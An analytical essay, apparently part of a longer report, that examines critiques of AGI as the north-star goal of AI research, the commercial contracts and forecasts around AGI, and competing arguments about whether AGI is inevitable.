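The fullest argument that AGI is a bad aim is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, two of them at Google, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing goals well. None of the traps began with AGI, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. This is easier to defend than the claim that AGI causes the traps, but it also means that dropping AGI would not get rid of them.

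People fall into what the paper calls the illusion of consensus when they use the same word and assume they share a goal. The paper contrasts AGI with fairness. Researchers who study fair algorithms now widely accept that the mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and reflect different values, so they argue about the values, whereas people who use "AGI" often don't notice that they disagree. Salvaggio, one of the paper's sixteen authors, found an example in a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They first described AGI as a machine that can do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. By the end, they were describing systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which, as Salvaggio points out, could describe an automated telephone switchboard.

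Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors accuse vague goals of "supercharging bad science" by leading to claims nobody can refute. Their example is a 2022 study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The study gave no reason to think the model had imagination in the psychological sense. They also complain that researchers explore their data, find something interesting and then write it up as if they had set out to test it. A vague goal makes this easier, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. Salvaggio adds that engineering success is different from scientific explanation, since a bridge that bears weight doesn't confirm that bridges understand gravity.

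Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a social or political choice as purely technical. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Roughly, they score an agent by the reward it can expect to collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula doesn't mention any person or culture, but Legg and Hutter still had to choose to define intelligence as collecting reward rather than, for example, knowing which rewards are worth having.

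The earlier study *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, found that definitions of AGI carry social and political values, often without stating them. It concluded that the definitions conflict partly because the values do. The definition in OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "economically valuable work", which gives little weight to looking after one's own children or parents, since nobody pays for it. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a machine against a well-educated adult, and so favour the abilities that schools teach and psychologists test. Either choice may be reasonable, but collecting more data about machines won't settle which is right.

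The fourth trap, the goal lottery, extends an idea from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In 2021 she described a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her best-known example is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Training these networks consists largely of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time. Chips that do this well became widely available because people wanted better graphics in video games. The paper cites Hooker's argument that this hardware was key to the revival of deep learning in the 2010s, after decades in which researchers had neglected it and the AI industry had concentrated on "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules.

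Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors argue that luck and incentives determine goals in the same way. Their main example is OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, which suits a company looking for revenue whether or not science should maximise economic value. The history of AGI gives them some support, since the aim returned through a few people who happened to know one another. But Hooker's case is an awkward precedent for them, because neural networks won partly by luck and also turned out to be extraordinarily good. A goal that people adopted through luck, rather than on its merits, might still have merit.

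"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Researchers incur it when they build something general and put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", from handling many kinds of task to handling data unlike anything in training, and criticizes most papers for never specifying which one they use. This generality also makes systems hard to test. Engineers test a pump under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no standard conditions to test. Salvaggio gives an example from policy, where some experts accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will later tell us how to solve the climate crisis.

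The last trap is "normalized exclusion", or leaving out people who ought to help set the goals. In the paper's example, even top universities have a fraction of the computing power that many companies use, so companies can set the direction of research because they can afford more computing. This happens in much of AI, but the problem is worst for AGI because current attempts to reach it depend on enormous scale. Salvaggio points out that labour unions have had little input into AGI, although its backers mostly agree that it will transform labour.

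The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals, so that others can check whether a system meets them. They should pursue many goals by many methods, and spread computing power more evenly among them instead of investing most of it in AGI. They should also let more people take part in setting goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and people the results will affect. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors accept that a single shared goal is sometimes vital, as in the response to climate change. If AI must have one, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

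### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end their paper by answering the view that AGI is a good goal and merely needs a better definition. The best example of such a definition is the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues, who modelled them on the levels of driving automation. The driving levels let engineers and regulators discuss self-driving cars without first agreeing on what counts as driving. Such a standard can link particular risks to each level, which makes some of the value judgements explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition might work.

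They give three reasons for preferring their own view:

- People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one large, unifying vision for the field, and this conflicts with having many specific goals.
- "Intelligence" and "general" have such strong associations that even careful researchers who use "AGI" will feed hype, when they should be helping the public to tell hype from reality.
- Technology should serve people's needs, and communities that chase AGI tend to lose sight of those needs.

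The first reason will persuade only someone who already accepts the recommendations, because it amounts to saying that AGI conflicts with pluralism. The second is as much an argument against the word as against the goal. OpenAI has already begun to play down the term "AGI" while continuing to build general systems, and "superintelligence" is hardly a more sober term for what comes next. The third reason is stronger, but the replacement it suggests is vaguer than AGI. One can at least try to measure whether a machine matches a well-educated adult, while "benefiting human beings" could justify almost any project, including OpenAI's, whose mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The paper's reply would be that we have well-established ways of finding out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. That is true once somebody has specified which patients and which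 needs, but then those specific goals guide the research and the unifying one adds little.

### The case for one shared aim

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defends the aim on the grounds that AGI could bring greater abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. These benefits are a reason to want AGI, but they don't explain why a whole field should organise itself around it, since specialised systems might provide many of them. A stronger defence is that a shared aim concentrates effort and makes progress measurable.

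Training a frontier model costs so much that hardly anyone could justify the expense for one application. A general model spreads the cost over thousands of uses, and an improvement in its reasoning can help both chemists and accountants. A common target also lets rival laboratories compare results and helps funders judge whether their money is achieving anything. For example, scores on ARC Prize's games rose rapidly in 2026. A field with fifty aims would have found it harder to concentrate so many people and so much computing power, and harder to notice when a method worked. Defenders of AGI also say that it inspires scientists to be ambitious. Salvaggio replies that the world has plenty of ambitious problems, which is true, but few of them have attracted as many talented people as AGI has.

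This is a good argument for concentration and for general models, but a weaker one for AGI in particular. The games gave researchers something to measure because ARC Prize wrote down rules and a score, without settling what AGI is. Computer chess, image recognition and machine translation also had clear targets for decades with no mention of AGI, and work on the last two of these narrow goals produced methods that later proved to be general.

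Concentrating on one approach also does harm when that approach is wrong. The paper's own example is the decades of neglect of neural networks, which supports pluralism even though neural networks are now the favourite. If the field had put everything into expert systems in the 1980s, it would have had nothing to fall back on. It recovered because a few stubborn people had kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable, and this is roughly what Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors want the field to allow for on purpose.

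### The traps at the end of 2026

Progress since the paper appeared has weakened its charge of bad science more than its other charges. In 2025 a critic could reasonably say that claims about AI's abilities often depended on vague terms and on benchmarks whose answers had leaked into the training data. That criticism is harder to make when a model wins games it has never seen or produces a mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line. These results show that AI systems can do difficult things, even if people disagree about what "understanding" or "imagination" means.

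The charge still applies to the step from "this system did something difficult" to "this system is AGI". Astra has two very different scores on the same games, and people who want to declare AGI can quote the higher one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also predicted that benchmarks like ARC's, intended to encourage new ideas, would become more leaderboards for companies to compete on. The four-month climb to 100% fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models improved very quickly.

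Researchers take on generality debt when they build a general system first and leave finding uses for it until later. This debt looks less serious than it did, because the same model now checks proofs and updates customer records. But buyers still have to test whether a system can do the particular job they have in mind. Astra's middling result on AutomationBench shows that being good at many hard things doesn't guarantee reliability at ordinary office tasks.

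In September 2026, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced AGI without defining it, which fits the paper's argument that the consensus on AGI is an illusion. But the disagreement has become worse, and so many people publicly contradicted them that it is now difficult to believe everyone means the same thing by AGI.

As for the goal lottery, progress has given AGI more of the engineering merit that the paper found lacking. It hasn't given AGI the societal merit, because a machine's abilities don't determine whether building it leaves people better off. Progress also hasn't resolved the complaint about exclusion, which is, if anything, stronger now that only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run. In 2024, before these developments, most of the researchers who replied to O'Donovan and colleagues already thought that industry had too much influence over what their field works on.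 More than three quarters of the respondents worked outside industry.

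## Do commercial interests explain the goal and its timelines?

If a few companies set the direction of AI research, money is the obvious explanation for their choice. Critics say that executives promise AGI soon because the promise attracts investment, and that the dates they give are sales talk. These are separate charges, because a company can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right. There is much better evidence that talk of AGI brings in money than that companies inflated their timelines.

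### How a vague goal could raise money

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AGI had become a way to end arguments about AI. Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *The Myth of AGI* (2025).

The argument starts with the vagueness of AGI, which Hanna and Bender call a "vague signifier". They note that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Without a fixed definition, no disappointing result can prove that a company is failing to reach AGI. But a vague goal in the far future is worth little to an investor, so companies also have to say that it is near. According to the AI Now Institute, they constantly put AGI "months or weeks away". The institute is exaggerating, since one of the claims it quotes is "as little as two years", but even two years is soon enough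 to interest a venture capitalist.

The launch of Stargate fits this account well. On 21 January 2025, President Trump, Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced a venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Hanna and Bender quote Son telling the press, "AGI is coming very, very soon." He added that AGI was not the goal, because superintelligence would follow and solve problems that nobody had thought people could solve. "This is the beginning of our golden age," he said. In the quoted passage, Son gave no definition or date. However, he was about to invest SoftBank's own money on the strength of this prediction, as well as promoting it to others.

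Some advocates use the promised benefits of AGI to justify the present drawbacks of pursuing it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that people are not set up to solve climate change together, so it makes sense to build more data centres and let AI solve it. The AI Now Institute replies that people who offered technological fixes in the past at least had to explain how those would work. It also argues that the pitch favours companies that are already large, because if bigger models and more computing power are the way to AGI, investment goes to the few firms that control the computing power.

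Governments also support the industry. The AI Now Institute describes the United States under both Biden and Trump as its "chief enabler". Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban after they wrote this.

Finally, present harms look minor if a machine is about to transform everything. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms, then seem to be quibbling. Hanna and Bender call AGI a cover for "abandoning the current social contract". They cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" while making goods almost free, and Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing power instead of a basic income.

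The claim that promises of AGI attract investment has the most support. The claim that they lead to official neglect is weaker, because talk of AGI also alarms people. In the polls discussed in the last section, a majority of likely voters supported a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently, which is a surprising result if talk of AGI is marketing. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe also advertise how powerful the products are, and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. That argument has some merit, but if both promises and warnings count as promotion, it is hard to see what companies could say about AGI that would count against the theory.

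The order of events is also a problem for the theory. Commercial interests didn't create the goal, though they can explain how it grew so large. The AI Now Institute dates the revival of AGI to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI adopted the term. But a small group of researchers had taken up the goal years earlier, when it was more likely to embarrass investors than attract them. Demis Hassabis hesitated to say the term aloud in 2010, and OpenAI began as a non-profit.

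A good pitch also cannot keep money coming indefinitely. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, hoping for general advances in AI and new military capabilities, but it failed by its own standards. The institute offers this as a warning about the present, but it could equally suggest that today's results matter, since funding in the 2020s has kept growing while the systems have kept improving.

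### A contract that put a price on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the clearest case of money depending on the term "AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied computing power. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft because selling a product to cover its costs would have changed its focus. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from that announcement onwards. The prefix "pre-" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

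If "AGI is near" was only a pitch, it was an odd one to make to an investor, because under the clause it meant that Microsoft's purchase might soon expire. Perhaps OpenAI took AGI seriously, or perhaps both companies thought it so remote that the clause didn't matter. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* leans towards the second explanation, calling the clause "probably an easy concession to make at the time".

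According to Willison, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, and that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

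The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as evidence of what AGI means to the industry, which is how critics quote it. OpenAI had limited how much its early backers could earn, and the clause stopped it from declaring AGI and cutting them off before it could pay them that amount. The figure is useless as a test of intelligence, because profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what a machine can do. But the companies needed a condition that accountants could check, and the charter's definition didn't provide one.

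On the day of the Stargate launch, Son announced that AGI would come very soon, while Microsoft (2025) assured its customers that its access to OpenAI's technology, its share of revenue and its exclusive rights would all continue through 2030. The threshold helps to explain this contrast, since Microsoft had little reason to worry about AGI as long as AGI required $100 billion in profits.

Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one or none. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that claiming AGI would be "senseless benchmark hacking". He preferred to wait for the world economy to grow at 10%, according to Reuters. Economists might well agree with him, but his test would also have kept Microsoft's licence in force for a very long time.

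In October 2025 the companies rewrote the agreement. The new terms, which Microsoft (2025) published, gave it a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AGI still had consequences, however:

- OpenAI could no longer settle the matter by declaring AGI, because an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration.
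- Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

A lot of money therefore depended on the panel's opinion. Reuters put OpenAI's payments at about 20% of its revenue and compared the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. Early bonds had vague conditions, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Newer ones rely on measurements such as wind speed at a named place, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for AGI.

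The companies solved the problem in April 2026 by removing AGI from their agreement, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI keeps paying the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that Business Chief put at US$38 billion (*OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what either company owes.

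So Greg Brockman's words had no effect on the contract when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies' business together has meanwhile grown very large. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

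Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have involved a similar condition. According to a report in The Standard, $35 billion of a planned $50 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. The filings that GeekWire examined confirm that going public was one trigger but redact the definition of the other, so it may or may not have been AGI. Amazon could also choose to pay early. By the end of July 2026 it had invested the full $50 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and no one had publicly given AGI as the reason.

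These contracts complicate the critics' account. Vagueness about AGI may help with publicity, but Microsoft had billions at stake and wanted a profit figure, then a panel, and finally terms that did not depend on AGI at all. OpenAI also had reasons to agree. According to Reuters, Altman told CNBC that the company was no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives, because AGI was a "near-term thing". A company that privately thought AGI was decades away would have had little reason to worry about such deals, but it would still have had good reason to say publicly that it was worried.

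### Were the timelines sales talk?

The best way to find out whether companies exaggerate is to compare their old forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the 18 months to October 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. AI experts underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most.

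Todd's forecasts were also wrong. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but AI improved even faster than he predicted, scoring 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes off unusually fast, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then. "Annualised" revenue is a company's current rate of earning, scaled up to a year. The table gives Todd's main comparisons.

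| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
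| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The survey in the last row is the most striking, because the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences was almost three decades too late. Schmidt was one of the few to foresee the result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction along these lines "pure fantasy". Both critiques cite Schmidt's remarks on data centres and climate change as an example of AGI hype. He may be wrong about the climate, but his enthusiasm for AI led to a better forecast about mathematics than most specialists' caution did.

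The record also undermines part of the critiques. The AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath as a test of closed questions with known answers that revealed little about whether AI could do anything new. Todd had a similar worry and expected a wider gap between solving such problems and having original insights. But within weeks of saturating the benchmark, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Critics can still say that proofs are a long way from curing cancer, but the claim that large models can only remix what people have already written is no longer credible.

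Todd also has an interest, because he writes a newsletter about AGI and was grading his own work. It is somewhat reassuring that he published his misses and that he erred in both directions. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks too high.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives a less flattering record. It had settled five predictions by August, and only one had come true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was wrong about how soon AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk about AI overtaking every human by the end of 2025, and Altman about agents joining the workforce that year. The tracker looks for the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to support a percentage. But missed dates are roughly what one would expect if leaders who say "six months" tend to mean six to 18 months.

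Eighteen months is also a short period. Many of these measures rise together when models improve, so the table has fewer independent tests than rows. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise only when progress is rapid. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 came from the same sort of optimism. The record is good evidence that recent timelines were not empty hype, but weaker evidence that company leaders will be right about the next ten years.

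*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because it came from forecasters who don't sell AI models. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress, where it could be measured, had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a preliminary figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. The scenario was too fast, but it evidently is possible to predict an aggressive timeline without having a product to sell. Superforecasters, who also had no product to sell, made less accurate predictions.

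### A more demanding milestone

The forecasts that Todd scored mostly concern benchmarks, revenue and particular tasks. A company that promises AGI is promising something broader, such as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

People who gave late dates for AI's success in mathematics were badly wrong, but late dates for this milestone could still be right. A benchmark score can jump once models become good at one kind of problem, whereas this milestone covers every occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one. AI could surpass nearly all accountants and programmers in 2028 and still fail to match the best tenth of therapists or diplomats for another twenty years. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that there have been none.

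People underestimated what AI could do in mathematics and software, and they may or may not be underestimating how soon it will outperform humans at everything else. A company that uses AI's results in mathematics to sell the promise of that broader success is extrapolating beyond the track record, and investors have most reason to be suspicious of that extrapolation.

### What a speaker's interest can tell us

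A forecaster's commercial interest makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years. A chief executive who needs capital would predict it 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. The prediction should then raise the investor's estimate only to about 34%. It is very weak evidence that AGI is coming, but it gives the investor no reason to go below 30%. That would take evidence about the technology, such as benchmark scores that had stopped rising.

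Google DeepMind and Altman have both made statements they would have been unlikely to volunteer if they wanted only to excite investors. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Altman had earlier admitted, according to Reuters, that AI still did some things poorly, such as complex reasoning and learning. These statements carry more weight because they went against the speakers' interests.

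But an AI company may want investors to hear that its AI is improving itself and regulators to hear that it isn't, so it is hard to tell which statement goes against its interest. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to help build better AI, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true. AI might be doing much of the work needed to keep progress steady while each new advance becomes harder to find. No simple rule about what Google wants people to believe would have predicted both statements.

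### An accurate forecast of a chosen goal

Even if the company leaders are also right about the next few years, they will not have shown that AI research had to pursue AGI. Todd attributed progress to four things: pretraining on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models more computing time to answer, and software that lets them work as agents. All four need funding, and his forecast that they would keep working through 2028 assumed that companies would keep investing in them.

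The critics' account can help explain why the forecasts were good. If a promise of AGI raises money, and the money buys the computing power that improves the models, then the promise helps bring about the predicted progress. Similarly, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling was accurate partly because chipmakers worked to it as a schedule for decades. A good track record therefore refutes the charge that AGI is a bubble based on empty talk, but it is consistent with the charge that investors' expectations steer the field.

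Those expectations may matter less than they did when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year for systems that already exist, and most don't need to believe in AGI to find a coding assistant useful. A company could earn that money while describing its aim as better software or better medicine. The spending plans are harder to justify in such modest terms. Reuters reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle alone planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly to meet AI's demand for computing power. They have other customers and other businesses, but earning a return on that much spending would take far more revenue than AI brings in today. Wages are the largest sum anyone could hope to capture, so investors have a reason to prefer a machine that can do most paid work over one that only helps with it.

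## Would AGI be built whatever anyone chose?

Investors have reasons to want AGI, but they and the companies they fund could change their minds. People who call AGI inevitable usually mean that if they did, someone else would build it. Obsolete, a newsletter that disputes this idea, quotes Sam Altman's short version from 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible."

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang would say that AGI is already here. Even if they are right, that would not mean it was inevitable, and no machine yet meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

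The arrival claim is that no one person, company or state can prevent AGI. Some people go further and say that everyone together couldn't. The first claim could be true and the second false, just as a city can end a traffic jam by charging cars to enter even though no single commuter can end it by staying at home. Much of the evidence for inevitability concerns what one actor can do alone.

### Mechanize's argument

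The most forceful recent case for inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the stream's arrival at the bottom. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose.

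Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, an invention tends to follow quickly, often from more than one person. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that have never met converge too. Before Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, currency, tax-collecting bureaucracies and cities laid out on a grid. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that around 2020 the world first had enough computing power to train GPT-4, which OpenAI did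 in 2022.

Next, they argue that societies can't hold back a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They accept that governments regulate nuclear power heavily and that nobody clones people, but they reply that coal and gas can replace nuclear power and that cloning would take decades to give any country an edge. Nothing could replace AI that can do any task, they argue, so a country that refused it would fall far behind.

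The last step in their argument is that AI will replace people. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same is true of virtually every job, so they expect AI that only assists people to be temporary. In their view, the only real choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to bring abundance and longer lives.

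The events of 2026 support them on one point, that no single company seems able to stop the rest. Within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release, Google and Anthropic had models that did almost as well on ARC Prize's games. If OpenAI had closed in August, the world might have waited only a few months for a comparable model. Unlike Hall and Héroult, who invented independently, these companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, which makes each of them easier to replace.

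A state that stopped alone would face the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a unilateral moratorium. It noted that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

### Would somebody else have invented it?

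Simultaneous invention is the oldest evidence that technology follows a fixed course. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly, a technology writer with determinist views, cites a history of the light bulb that names 23 people who invented one before Edison. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

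But a list of coincidences shows only that they are possible. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at studies that sample ordinary research, which find that coincidences are rare. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of protein structures found 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of American patents.

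Clancy uses such figures to estimate what would happen if an inventor gave up. If each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that someone else publishes the abandoned idea, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54% (0.97^20) and 67% (0.98^20), so the average idea is far from inevitable.

AGI is not an average idea, though. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common when people know in advance that an idea will be big. Thousands of people are trying to build AGI, and several companies are spending billions on it. If the chance of someone succeeding were 30% each year, the chance of nobody succeeding in 20 years would be below 0.1%. The low figures for ordinary papers are good evidence against a general law of technology, but they are weak evidence about AGI.

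Kelly admits that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions came back. Wars have provided something close to this by cutting scientists off from one another. After 1914, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely studied. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

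Yet the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other. Both governments were trying to build the bomb and feared that the other would get it first, while no such race led to the new branch of geometry. The hydrogen bomb therefore fits Mechanize's narrower argument, about decisive advantages, much better than its broad claim that humanity makes roughly the same discoveries in roughly the same order.

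Different histories could also lead to the same technology by different routes. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that there are vastly more possible technologies than people can explore, and that those with an early lead, often for accidental reasons, tend to keep it. But Clancy also suggests that the useful possibilities may be few, and that inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution can't. People have been looking ahead to a thinking machine since Turing. They might well have reached one by several routes, and the hardware lottery helped decide which one they took.

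### The wheel and the transformer

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He named the view he was criticizing after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved and who will be damned.

Drago's main historical example is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. He replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of using carts. He adds that Roman concrete was so good that nobody could reproduce it for nearly two thousand years.

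These cases refute the idea that every society takes up the same technologies in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the arrival claim, because Mesoamerica was isolated from societies that used carts. Wheeled transport came once that isolation ended, and Drago concedes that Mexico City has cars today. A country that neglected AGI now would have competitors and could see what it was missing.

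Drago's examples from AI are more relevant. Google published the design of the transformer when keeping it secret would probably have been more profitable. OpenAI's first donors expected no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though, according to Drago, most people at the company did not expect it to succeed. Each of these decisions advanced a technology that was not yet profitable, and he thinks they have brought general intelligence decades closer.

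"Decades" is probably an overestimate. Several companies wanted better machine translation, computing was getting cheaper, and someone else might have found a design like the transformer within a few years. But the example of GPT-4 is also weaker than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nvidia's sales reached the level needed for GPT-4's computing power partly because people had already decided to spend money on developing AI systems like it.

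Drago also complains that no evidence could count against Mechanize's thesis. Its defenders can treat every technology people develop as confirmation, and if people don't develop one, they can answer that it offered no decisive advantage or that too little time has passed, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues say about cloning. This is a fair criticism of any claim without a date. Barnett and colleagues could meet it by stating in advance which technologies count as decisive and how long societies can resist them. For example, the forecast "Machines will do 90% of today's jobs by 2045" could prove false, but their essay contains nothing that specific.

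### Sooner or later, or now?

Long before Mechanize existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward a more careful version of the thesis in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he called the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, general progress will in time make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, building an electronic computer took a large institution in the 1940s, but a student can now do it with cheap parts.

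Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. A permanent ban on AGI would aim for the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that a ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove.

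The conjecture would be true even if people first built AGI in 2400. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, and on what individuals and institutions choose. He also notes that people who have a capability need not use it. One can therefore accept that AGI will be built eventually and still deny that it must be built now, in a particular form, or in a particular order relative to other technologies.

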